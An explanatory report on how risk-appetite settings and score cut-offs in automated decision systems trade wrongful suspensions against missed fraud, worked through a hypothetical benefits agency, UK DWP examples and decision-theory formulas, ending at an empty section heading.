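# Risk appetite in automated decision systems: what a balanced setting means and who should set it

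## What is a risk-appetite setting?

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a case to decide it or to prepare a decision for a human official. Banks use such systems to grant loans, insurers to price policies, employers to sort job applicants and governments to check welfare claims. Because the evidence is nearly always incomplete, any such system will sometimes act against people it should have left alone and sometimes let through what it should have stopped. A risk-appetite setting is the adjustable part of the system that fixes how much harm from these errors is acceptable in return for what the system achieves. The setting can be a number, a ceiling on harm, or a menu choice such as "cautious", "balanced" or "bold".

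### A benefits agency with 10,000 claims

A hypothetical government agency pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes. It has 10,000 claims to pay and knows that a few are fraudulent, with claimants hiding savings or inventing a tenancy, for example. It cannot investigate them all, so it buys a program from a software company. The program compares each claim with old claims that investigators have settled, and gives it a higher score the more it resembles past frauds. The agency picks a cut-off score and suspends payment on every claim above it. An investigator later reviews the suspended claims and either ends or restores each benefit.

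One claimant has moved house twice in a year and shares a bank account with her sister. Both facts are common in past fraud cases, so her claim gets a high fraud score. She has done nothing wrong, but her payment does not arrive and her rent is due on Friday. Another claimant made up his tenancy but filled in the form neatly. His claim gets a low score, and the agency pays him on time.

This agency is invented, but its parts exist in practice. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began using a machine-learning model in 2021 on requests for advances, which are repayable sums that support people until their first Universal Credit payment. The legal magazine Counsel describes the same two steps, in which the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score and staff review the claims above a threshold. Staff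 then approve or refuse the advance. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, they do not see the risk rating, and they receive some control-group cases mixed in with the high-risk ones.

The suspensions came from data matching, which compares claimants' records with those of other bodies. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which draws on freedom-of-information requests, found that DWP's Risk Review Team used this method, and not the scoring models, to check benefits already in payment. When the MP Kate Osamor asked for totals, DWP had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them. Those figures do not show how many of the remaining claims were fraudulent. Stevens, in *Risky business*, quotes Osamor telling Parliament in January 2022 that constituents had gone without payment for months, in the worst case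 for 11. A comment in the Big Issue welcomed news that DWP no longer routinely suspends the claims its system flags. The invented agency combines scoring with suspension, which DWP seems largely to have kept separate.

### The model and the setting

The agency's system combines a model, which estimates how likely fraud is, with a setting, which determines how high that estimate must be for the agency to act. Much confusion comes from treating the two as one.

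*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the same division in a bank. A learning algorithm uses the transactions of past customers who did and did not repay their loans to produce a model. The model takes a new applicant's transactions and estimates the probability of repayment. The system then uses that probability and the bank's business objectives to determine who gets a loan. Two banks could therefore use the same model and still lend to different people if their objectives differ.

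If a model gives each of a hundred claims a 30 per cent chance of fraud and investigators find fraud in about thirty of them, the estimate was sound. Deciding whether a 30 per cent chance is enough to stop somebody's rent money also requires a value judgement about how bad a wrongful suspension is compared with a missed fraud, which no amount of data on past claims can settle.

*Risk* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes a related distinction in decision theory between pessimism, which is a matter of belief, and cautiousness, which is a matter of choice. A pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence supports. A cautious person may have the probabilities exactly right and still avoid the worst outcome, even if that gives a worse result on average. An agency whose model overstates the chance of fraud is pessimistic, and the remedy is to retrain the model.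 Trendall reports that DWP has promised to do this, partly because its model refers claimants aged 35 and over more often, although those referrals are less often correct. An agency with an accurate model and a very low cut-off is cautious, and retraining will not change that. The agency is being cautious with public money, but its setting looks reckless to a claimant whose rent is due, so the label "cautious" means little until someone names the loss the setting guards against.

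The division is not exact. Some scores only rank claims from most to least suspicious, so a cut-off selects, for example, the top few hundred claims rather than those above a definite probability. Developers also make value judgements earlier, when they decide which old cases count as fraud. Philosophers call the chance of error that comes with choices of method and background assumption "epistemic risk". A system can also have a setting that nobody remembers choosing. If the software arrives with a cut-off of 50 per cent and the agency leaves it unchanged, that is the agency's setting. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes a similar point, that companies building the most advanced AI who state no limit on risk still define one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, in a form that most outsiders cannot read.

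### Errors, benefits and harms

The woman's suspension is a *wrong flag*, or false positive, which is an action against a case that did not warrant it. The man with the invented tenancy is a *missed case*, or false negative, which is a case that warranted action and got none. Raising the cut-off tends to reduce wrong flags and increase missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse.

Which error is worse depends on the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying a sound aircraft wastes some hours, while flying a defective one may kill people, so hardly anyone disputes that a needless delay is the lesser error. People do disagree about which error is worse in decisions about benefits. A *trade-off ratio* is the number of wrong flags that someone considers as bad as one missed case. An official with a ratio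 of five considers five wrongful suspensions as bad as one missed fraud. A *harm limit* is a ceiling on the amount or probability of harm, whatever the benefit, such as a rule that the agency may wrongly suspend no more than a fixed number of claimants a month.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that warrant action, which in this example is the share of the 10,000 claims that are fraudulent. When fraud is rare, even a good model can flag more legitimate claims than fraudulent ones.

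*Operational benefit* is what the system achieves for its purpose, which for the agency means stopping fraud and saving investigators' time. *Harm* is the loss that the system's action or inaction causes to anyone, including people who never chose to use it. It covers both the woman's rent arrears and the public money that the fraudulent claimant collects. The number of wrong flags is a poor measure of harm by itself, because a claimant may never notice a flag that an investigator clears the same afternoon but may lose her home if clearing it takes 11 months. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment therefore considers how promptly claimants are paid as well as the statistics on who gets referred.

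In this report, the software company is the *provider*, and the agency, which puts the system to use, is the *operator* ("deployer" in European law). A *user* is an individual who uses a system on their own behalf, such as a driver or an investor, so the benefits case has no user. Claimants are among the *affected people*, who bear a system's harms whether or not they use it or gain from it.

### Risk appetite and its neighbours

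The term "risk appetite" comes from the management of organisations. The standard vocabulary is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Risk management* (2022), which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The vocabulary defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or an interested party to bear the risk that remains after safeguards, in order to achieve its objectives. It does not define risk capacity or risk threshold, though managers use both terms.

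Sources define these terms differently. Some business guidance uses "risk tolerance" to mean the most risk a firm can bear, which is closer to capacity. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, it means the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which a developer commits not to exceed. This is society's limit on harm, whereas the ISO tolerance belongs to whoever pursues the objective. Definitions of "risk" also vary. ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that definition but, like most people, use the word only for possible losses.

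From here on, *risk appetite* means the amount and kind of risk that someone is willing to accept in pursuit of an aim, and "risk" means possible harm to anyone. The neighbouring terms have these senses:

| Term | Meaning | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | What someone is willing to accept for the sake of the aim | Some wrongful suspensions, in order to reduce fraud |
| Risk tolerance | Readiness to bear what remains after safeguards | Living with the errors that human review fails to catch |
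| Risk capacity | The most someone could bear before serious failure | The agency can survive many complaints and lawsuits; a claimant may not cope with one missed payment |
| Risk threshold | A level of risk that triggers a response | The director must step in if wrongful suspensions pass a stated share |

A risk threshold applies to the agency's operations as a whole. The *cut-off* is the score above which the system acts on a single claim, although *Counsel* and many other sources call this a threshold too.

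### When the loss falls on someone else

The word "appetite" works reasonably well for a firm that puts its own money into a new product, because the firm decides how much to risk and takes the profit or loss. The fit is imperfect, since managers make the decision and shareholders bear the loss, but shareholders also stand to gain and can usually sell their shares. Losses also limit the firm's risk-taking, because a firm that loses more than it can bear fails.

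Little of this applies to the agency. Its cut-off puts the claimant's income at stake, and a wrongful suspension does the agency almost no immediate harm, so the agency's own risk capacity places no useful limit on the harm to claimants. The standard vocabulary makes this problem easy to overlook. The Bureau of Indian Standards text covers risks "faced by organizations", and if risk is an effect on objectives, a claimant's missed rent payment counts only so far as it affects one of the agency's objectives, such as paying honest claimants on time or staying out of court. The text notes that one party's opportunity may be another's threat, and it counts the values of outside parties as part of an organisation's context, but its definition of risk appetite refers only to the organisation.

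Adding up everyone's gains and losses without regard to who bears them would include the claimant's rent, but it would also erase a distinction that most people care about. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* observes that maximising expected utility, which weights each outcome's value by its probability, makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger for some advantage and exposing another person to it for the same purpose. Yet according to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of the risks that AI models take when they choose for different beneficiaries, humans are often, though not always, more risk-averse when they decide for others. An official's willingness to gamble with her own savings is therefore a poor guide to setting the cut-off.

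A 2007 model by the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson distinguishes three parties to a decision about risk: those who decide, those who gain and those who are exposed to the risk. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, explain that these are roles, so one person can hold two or all three.

The agency decides how much risk of each error to accept. Wrongful suspensions expose honest claimants to loss and benefit taxpayers, while missed fraud benefits fraudulent claimants at taxpayers' risk. A high cut-off, which misses more fraud, therefore also imposes a risk, but it spreads the loss thinly over millions of people, whereas a wrong flag harms a single household. The groups also overlap, because many claimants pay tax and all of them need the benefit system to stay solvent.

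Hermansson and Hansson attach seven questions to the three roles, and the agency's answers are mostly uncomfortable:

- *How far do the exposed benefit from their exposure?* An honest claimant gains a little from a system with less fraud in it, and far less than she loses if her own payment stops.
- *Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?* The model supplies no formula. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand note that the answer depends on the moral theory one brings to it.
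- *Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?* Back pay helps, and a hardship payment during the review helps more. Neither reverses an eviction.
- *How far do the exposed decide on their own exposure?* The claimant chose to apply, but she had no say in the cut-off and may have no other income.
- *Do they have the relevant information?* Usually not. Of the 51 requests about DWP's fraud detection that Currie and Spring examined, the department fully answered seven. It commonly argued that disclosure would help fraudsters to game the system, which is a serious reason for secrecy about the details, and a weaker one for secrecy about how often the system is wrong.
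- *Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?* The claimant's young children are the obvious case.
- *Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?* The agency does, at least in reputation and budget, when it can report savings. DWP's permanent secretary told MPs that its advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, according to Trendall.

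Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, later turned the model into a three-step method for finding troubling combinations of roles. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to a type of blockchain network, singles out two. In the first, a party decides and gains without matching exposure to the risk, which encourages risk-taking and dilutes accountability. In the second, a party is exposed without gaining or deciding. The agency is close to the first position, and the honest claimant is close to the second, though she has some stake in the system's solvency.

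These questions do not give the agency a cut-off. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand present them as a supplement to calculations of probability and consequence, which the agency would still need. The map of roles shows whose willingness to take risks the setting reflects, and that varies greatly between systems. An investor who picks "bold" for her own savings makes the decision, stands to gain and bears any loss. A driver who picks an assertive mode for a self-driving car also holds all three roles, but the pedestrian at the crossing only bears the possible loss.

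## How does the setting change the amount of benefit and harm?

Whoever sets the agency's cut-off decides how many honest claimants lose their payments for each fraud the agency stops. A short formula relates this ratio to the cut-off if the agency can convert the model's scores into probabilities of fraud. The formula takes as given the value of stopping a fraud and the harm of a wrongful suspension, because weighing them is a separate problem.

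### From a trade-off ratio to a cut-off

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Suspending a fraudulent claim gains B compared with paying it, and suspending an honest claim costs H compared with paying it. Suspension does more good than harm on average when

pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The agency forgoes B when it misses a fraud, so the trade-off ratio r equals B/H, and the cut-off becomes 1/(1 + r). An official with a ratio of ten should suspend every claim with a probability of fraud above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Of eleven claims exactly at that cut-off, on average one is fraudulent and ten are honest, so the official considers the benefit of suspending them equal to the harm.

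Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets out the general form, which assigns a value to each of the four combinations of action and truth. H is the value of paying an honest claim minus the value of suspending it, and B is the value of suspending a fraudulent claim minus the value of paying it. Casual Inference's blog tutorial *Machine learning models for decision making in Python* gives a medical example. It scores a missed cancer at −100, a needless referral at −1, a correct referral at +1 and a healthy patient left alone at 0. Referring a patient with cancer is therefore worth 101 points more than not referring them, and referring a healthy patient is worth 1 point less, so the cut-off is 1/102, just under 1 per cent.

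Only the ratio of B to H affects the decision. If both became ten times larger, the cut-off would stay the same. If one agency's wrongful suspensions last a day and another's last a year, the two could still have the same cut-off if the second also had far more to lose from each missed fraud, but the total harm would be very different.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the ratio that a cut-off implies. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) bases a method for evaluating medical predictions on this idea, because the probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment shows how that patient weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. The odds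 at 20 per cent are one to four, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If his cut-off were 50 per cent, he would consider them equally bad.

A benefits agency that has left its software on a 50 per cent cut-off is in effect treating a wrongful suspension as equal to a missed fraud, whether or not anyone there believes that. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has the same one-to-one ratio built in, because it counts every error equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

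A single cut-off for everyone also assumes that the stakes are the same in every case. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make that assumption explicit in their model of pretrial detention, which treats all violent crimes as equally costly and all detentions as equally costly. They note that the assumption can be relaxed but that individual costs are often hard to estimate. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the cut-off depends on the size of the payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 per cent of it otherwise. On these figures the cut-off is about 34 per cent for a $20 payment and under 4 per cent for a $1,000 payment, so the bank should refuse some large payments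 that are very probably legitimate. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency would need a higher cut-off for a claimant with no savings than for one who could manage for a month.

### Three settings for 10,000 claims

Suppose that 200 of the agency's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a base rate of 2 per cent. The model's scores follow a bell curve in each group. Honest claims average 0 and fraudulent claims average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so the two curves overlap considerably. Under these assumptions, the odds that a claim with score s is fraudulent are

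p / (1 − p) = (200 / 9,800) × e^(2s − 2)

The odds that a claim with a given score is fraudulent are the product of two factors. The first is the odds of fraud before anyone looks at the claim, and the second is how many times more common that score is among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. The agency should suspend the claim when the product exceeds 1/r. For a ratio r of ten, the product reaches this threshold at a score of about 1.79.

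| Trade-off ratio | Cut-off as a probability | Cut-off as a score | Honest claimants suspended | Frauds caught | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 2.14 | 158 | 89 | 111 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.79 | 356 | 116 | 84 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.45 | 723 | 142 | 58 |

Raising the ratio from five to ten catches 27 more frauds and suspends 198 more honest claimants, or about seven for each extra fraud. Raising it from ten to twenty catches 26 more frauds and suspends 367 more honest claimants, or about 14 for each extra fraud. The number of wrongful suspensions per extra fraud rises because the agency takes the most suspicious claims first, and each further step down the list reaches claims that look increasingly like ordinary ones.

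At a ratio of ten, the agency suspends an average of about three honest claimants for every fraud it catches, but about ten for each of the last frauds it catches. The average is lower because it includes the easy cases at the top of the list. A minister who would refuse to suspend ten honest claimants to catch one fraud may find the setting tolerable if shown only the average. Anyone considering a lower cut-off should therefore ask how many more honest claimants would be suspended for each additional fraud caught.

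The trade-off ratio also does not predict how many errors of each kind will occur, though lawyers have long been tempted to read it that way. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many have taken him to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 per cent certain (ten chances in eleven). Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, traces such formulas for the standard of proof to a 1968 article by John Kaplan. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a 91 per cent standard could produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and how many defendants are guilty.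 In the benefits case, a ratio of ten leads to 356 wrongful suspensions and 84 missed frauds, or about four to one.

People with different ratios will also disagree about whether a given setting is worth using at all. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues measure this with *net benefit*, which divides the number of wrong flags by the chosen ratio and subtracts the result from the number of correct flags. They express it per patient, but the agency can use totals. For an official with a ratio of ten, the middle setting is worth 116 frauds minus a tenth of 356, which is equivalent to catching about 80 frauds without any wrongful suspensions. The high cut-off in the table is worth about 73 to this official and the low one about 70, so the setting given by the formula is the best of the three. An official with a ratio of five would rather suspend nobody than use the low cut-off, because its 723 wrongful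 suspensions count as the equivalent of about 145 frauds, more than the 142 it catches.

The default cut-off of 50 per cent does badly by either official's standard. It suspends only 16 honest claimants, but it catches only 34 of the 200 frauds. It is still the most accurate setting, with about 98.2 per cent of decisions correct, against 95.6 per cent for a ratio of ten. Suspending nobody would be 98 per cent accurate, because 98 per cent of claims are honest.

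### What a better model changes

All the results in the table lie on one curve, which runs from suspending nobody to suspending everybody, and changing the setting only moves the system along it. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes the same limit in a medical system that either releases cases or sends them for review. The study tested seven values of the system's error setting, from 0.01 to 0.30, and found that changing it shifted the balance between the burden of review and the risk of releasing the wrong cases but did not remove the trade-off.

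Better evidence shifts the whole curve, so the agency can catch more fraud while suspending fewer honest claimants. If it obtained a model that gave fraudulent claims an average score of 2.5 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, a ratio of ten would lead to 291 wrongful suspensions and 146 frauds caught. That is 65 fewer wrongful suspensions and 30 more frauds caught than with the old model. Changing the old model's cut-off could not have achieved both improvements.

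Cullerne Bown makes a similar distinction in criminal justice. DNA fingerprinting should make verdicts more accurate in all cases, whereas allowing evidence of previous convictions may reduce wrongful acquittals but increase wrongful convictions. He regards the first kind of policy as unproblematic and the second as the real difficulty. The practical lesson for the agency is to look for better evidence before arguing over the cut-off, although better evidence has its own drawbacks, such as requests for more of claimants' private records.

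The agency must still choose who benefits from a better model. It could keep catching 116 frauds and cut wrongful suspensions from 356 to about 107, or it could keep suspending 356 honest claimants and catch about 152 frauds. With the ratio of ten, the improvement is split between these two aims, and a different ratio would change the split.

A change of setting can also look like a better model. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) compared models at a fixed cut-off of 50 per cent, and those that drew on a language model's knowledge appeared to do better. The advantage disappeared once each model, including the one used for comparison, had its own cut-off, chosen on the original data. Similarly, a supplier may tell the agency that its new program catches more fraud at the same cut-off, when the program may only be giving everyone higher scores. The agency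 should compare how many frauds each program catches for the same number of wrongful suspensions.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose fraud now falls to 1 per cent of claims, perhaps because word of the suspensions has spread. There are 100 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones. Using the same model and score cut-off of 1.79, the agency suspends 360 honest claimants to catch 58 frauds. Wrongful suspensions have hardly changed, but the number of frauds caught has halved.

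The cut-off no longer corresponds to a ratio of ten. A claim with a score of 1.79 used to have odds of fraud of one to ten, but halving the base rate roughly halves those odds, to about one to twenty. The agency is now in effect treating one missed fraud as being as bad as twenty wrongful suspensions. To restore the ratio of ten, it would have to raise the cut-off to about 2.15, which would suspend 158 honest claimants and catch 44 frauds. The ratio can change like this without any change to the software, and the agency may not notice because the total number of suspensions falls only from about 473 to 418.

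The same effect can make a system look much better in testing than it does in use. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three datasets. In the two datasets where most or all cases were positive, about 95 per cent of its flags were correct on average. In the third, where about one case in ten was positive, 18 per cent were correct. A calculation that accounted for the base rate had predicted almost exactly that result.

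Elkan proved that a simple correction works when only the base rate has changed. An equivalent rule in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) divides a claim's old odds by the old base-rate odds and multiplies the result by the new base-rate odds. In the agency's case, this turns odds of 1/10 into (1/10) × (1/99) ÷ (1/49), or about 1/20. The agency can then apply its 9.1 per cent cut-off to the corrected probabilities.

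The correction assumes that honest and fraudulent claims each still score as they did before, which can be wrong. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested a tool that checks software projects' automation files for signs of poor practice. In a set of historical files, 31.5 per cent had such signs. At that rate, the tool's earlier error rates implied that 77.9 per cent of its alerts would be correct, but only 71.7 per cent were, because the false alarm rate among sound files had risen from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent. The agency faces a similar danger if fraudsters learn which answers arouse suspicion. It would then need recent, investigated claims to work out how likely fraud is at each score.

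### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula compares a cut-off with the true probability of fraud, but the agency has only the model's estimate. A model is *calibrated* if its estimates match the rates of fraud that investigators find. Many models rank claims well without being calibrated, so a score between zero and one may not be the probability of fraud.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an extreme example that divides all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The order of patients by risk stays the same, so measures of ranking are unaffected. But a man whose risk is 40 per cent is told that it is 4 per cent and declines a biopsy he would have wanted. If the agency's original model had the same fault, the 9.1 per cent cut-off would stop only claims with a true probability of fraud of about 91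 per cent or more. The agency would suspend almost no honest claimants and catch about four of the 200 frauds. It would believe it was treating a missed fraud as ten times as bad as a wrongful suspension, when in effect it was doing the reverse.

Overestimating the probability of fraud harms claimants. If the original model reported twice the true probability for claims near the cut-off, the agency would suspend every claim with a true probability above about 4.5 per cent. It would wrongly suspend about 757 claims instead of 356, and catch 144 frauds instead of 116. An outsider who saw only the official cut-off could not detect this, so publishing the cut-off is of limited use without evidence that the model is calibrated.

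Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that the agency's decisions are still the best available if the model puts each claim on the same side of the cut-off as its true probability, even if the model's estimates are otherwise wrong. At a ratio of ten, for example, estimating a 60 per cent chance as 90 per cent does not affect any suspension. If the base rate is uncertain, however, the model must be calibrated across the whole range in which the correct cut-off might lie.

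To check this, investigators must examine some claims just below the cut-off as well as those above it. Otherwise the agency never learns how many of the claims it pays are fraudulent. If the model ranks claims correctly but its probabilities are exaggerated, as Elkan observed of one common type of model, the agency can keep the model and look for the score at which one claim in eleven is fraudulent. That score is the right cut-off for a ratio of ten, whatever probability the model assigns to it.

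## What different things can such a setting control?

The agency's trade-off ratio compares one kind of error with another. A control labelled "risk appetite" may instead cap total harm, guard against rare disasters, require better evidence or send more cases to a person. Some designs combine several of these functions under one name.

### The weight of harm against benefit

The simplest control is a weight, w, in the sum that the system tries to maximise:

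benefit − w × harm

The agency's net benefit is the number of frauds it catches minus w times the number of honest claimants it suspends, where w is one divided by the trade-off ratio. The weight does not limit how many honest claimants the agency may suspend, so suspensions continue as long as the additional frauds caught outnumber w times the additional honest claimants suspended.

Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, use weights of this kind in a simulated defence of a small computer network. The defending software gains 10 points for every step in which no important machine is compromised and loses 800 if an attacker takes one. It loses 30 points for resetting one intermediate machine and 50 for resetting the whole network. If we ignore the points it could earn later, the software should reset one machine if that lowers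 the chance of losing an important one by more than 3.75 percentage points (30/800). A hospital that needs to avoid interruptions might set the penalty for the same reset at 200 points, and the reset would then have to lower the chance by more than 25 percentage points.

Booker and Musman chose their scores "somewhat arbitrarily" and intend users to supply their own. Users may struggle to predict the effects of their scores, because some of the best strategies for this simplified problem had more than 100,000 branching points. The software also lets users enter their prior beliefs about the state of the network and the responses they prefer or require. An anxious user could therefore make the software more defensive through pessimism rather than caution, by overstating the chance of an attack.

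A self-driving car at a red light gives a more troubling example. Lopez-Miguel (2023), in *Stop at red?*, a three-page conference paper, values a journey at one divided by its length in minutes, so shorter is better, and subtracts a risk-aversion factor M multiplied by the chance of a crash. Suppose the journey takes 50 minutes and stopping adds one. Leaving out two very small terms, the car stops if

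M × chance of a crash > 1/50 − 1/51

M must be about 78.4 for the car to stop whenever the chance of a crash exceeds five in a million. Lopez-Miguel picked that probability from the "remote" band of an industrial safety standard and used no real traffic data.

With the same factor, a car would drive very differently on other journeys. The formula gives a saved minute much more weight on a five-minute trip, so a car with M at 78.4 would run the light unless the chance of a crash exceeded about 420 in a million. A passenger who believed she had chosen a fixed level of caution would face far more danger on a short trip. The formula also counts only the health of people inside the cars, so it leaves out injuries to pedestrians.

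### A limit on total harm

With a harm limit, the agency catches as much fraud as it can while keeping harm at or below a ceiling:

maximise benefit, provided that harm ≤ L

A weight and a limit can lead to different cut-offs on the same evidence. Wheeler tries both in *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, a blog post on pretrial detention. If an average crime costs society $10,000 and holding a defendant for 90 days costs $4,700, detention is worthwhile only when the chance of a crime is above 47 per cent. Wheeler then takes just under 3,000 real cases and supposes that the public will accept no more than 200 crimes by released defendants. Staying within that limit means detaining about 1,500 people, which lowers the cut-off to 36 per cent. Wheeler warns that the model behind these figures greatly overestimates crime, and the $4,700 leaves out defendants' lost wages.

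The limit implies a price. Detaining the last defendant at the 36 per cent cut-off costs $4,700 and prevents 0.36 of a crime on average, so the public is paying about $13,000 for each crime prevented, although the first calculation valued a crime at $10,000. In general, the price of a limit is the extra benefit that one more unit of permitted harm would bring. For the benefits agency, with 200 frauds among 10,000 claims and the original model, the prices are as follows:

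| Limit on wrongful suspensions | Frauds caught | Extra frauds caught per extra suspension allowed | Implied trade-off ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 96 | 0.17 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 120 | 0.09 | 11.1 |

An agency that limits wrongful suspensions to 200 misses one fraud for every six further wrongful suspensions it avoids. Anyone with the agency's data can work out this ratio from the limit, even if a minister refuses on principle to say how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable to catch one fraud.

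An agency gives something up to meet a limit only if the limit changes what the agency does. An official with a ratio of ten would stop at 356 wrongful suspensions anyway, so a limit of 400 would make no difference.

### Limits when the number of errors varies

The number of wrongful suspensions will vary from month to month, so the agency has to say what keeping to a limit means. It could require an average of no more than 200, in which case it would exceed 200 in roughly half of all months. A *chance constraint* is stricter and limits the probability of going over:

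probability(harm > L) ≤ ε

If ε is 5 per cent and errors occur independently, the agency must aim for an average of about 178 errors a month to stay within 200 in 95 months out of 100. It needs a larger margin if errors cluster, for example because a faulty file affects many claims.

These calculations assume that the agency knows its error rate at each cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method for choosing the cut-off from a sample of settled cases instead. The operator defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each case and picks a limit, α, on the average loss. As *NL2RCtrl* (2026) sets out the method, it selects the least conservative setting for which

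(total loss in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of cases in the sample. The added 1 treats the next case as if it will go as badly as possible.

Suppose the agency has investigated 999 claims chosen at random and wants to suspend honest claimants in no more than 2 per cent of all cases. The total loss is the number of honest claimants in the sample whom a given cut-off would have suspended. The agency can use the lowest cut-off that keeps the total loss at 19 or below, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is 2 per cent. With a sample of 99 claims, it could allow only one wrongful suspension. A smaller sample therefore makes the system more cautious even if α stays the same.

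The guarantee holds on average for new claims that resemble the sample. It does not cover a sudden change in the population, and the errors may still fall mostly on one group of claimants. The original method also requires that a more conservative setting never increase the loss. Setting a car to brake more readily may break this rule, because the car may hit fewer pedestrians but be hit from behind more often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses this problem for systems that choose actions, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to losses that break the rule and to several adjustable parameters at once.

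### Aversion to rare, large losses

Suppose the agency can compare claims with bank records by hand or automatically. The manual check wrongly suspends 10 claimants every month. The automatic check wrongly suspends nobody in 99 months out of 100, but in the remaining month a corrupted file causes it to suspend 1,000. Both average 10 wrongful suspensions a month, so giving more weight to average harm would not favor either check.

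A tail-loss measure can, because it looks only at the worst outcomes. The most common one is *expected shortfall*, the average harm across a chosen share of the worst cases. For the manual check, the worst 5 per cent of months average 10 suspensions, like every other month. For the automatic check, the worst five months in a hundred include one with 1,000 suspensions and four with none, so they average 200. The agency could add this figure to the sum it tries to minimise:

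average harm + k × average harm in the worst 5 per cent of months

The two checks are equal when k is zero, and the manual check is better when k is positive. The share matters too, since the automatic check averages 1,000 suspensions in its worst 1 per cent of months.

This aversion has a practical reason. Staff can restore 10 payments in a day, but a claimant in a batch of 1,000 may wait months. Her chance of a wrongful suspension is the same under either check, but the suspension is likely to harm her more under the automatic one.

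Banks also use *value at risk*, the loss they expect not to exceed in a given share of cases. At the 95 per cent level, it is 10 for the manual check and zero for the automatic one. The automatic check ranks as safer by this measure because value at risk does not reflect how bad the worst months are.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates 500,000 sessions with an AI agent that serves a financial firm's customers and can move money. The firm defines an "acceptance set", the range of harm it is willing to accept. In each session, financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches must each stay under a limit in the worst cases, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe must be at most one in 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee regard this set as the firm's risk-appetite statement.

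The financial limit is $2,500. With no safeguards, the simulated value at risk at the 99 per cent level is about $17,000, and the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions, is about $166,000. As the firm adds human review and ways of undoing transactions, value at risk falls below $2,500, but expected shortfall never does because review does not always catch the occasional irreversible transfer, typically of about $80,000. Two firms with the same system and limit could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to use the system, depending on which measure they chose. The catastrophe limit of one in 1,000 sessions is also weaker than it sounds, because it would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year in a firm that handles a million sessions.

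Nagaraj and Lee then add a safeguard that makes some irreversible transfers impossible, and find the lowest-cost mix of safeguards that meets every limit. Relaxing the data limit by one unit would save 0.48 units of safeguard cost, and relaxing the compliance limit by one unit would save 0.30. Relaxing the catastrophe limit, which sounds the most important, would save nothing. It has no effect on the firm's choices because the financial limit already requires the firm to rule out about 99 per cent of irreversible transfers, while the catastrophe limit alone would require about 90 per cent.

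That result depends on the parameter values, which Nagaraj and Lee chose for illustration. They note that other values could make the catastrophe limit bind. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They call their paper preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed.

### How much evidence to demand

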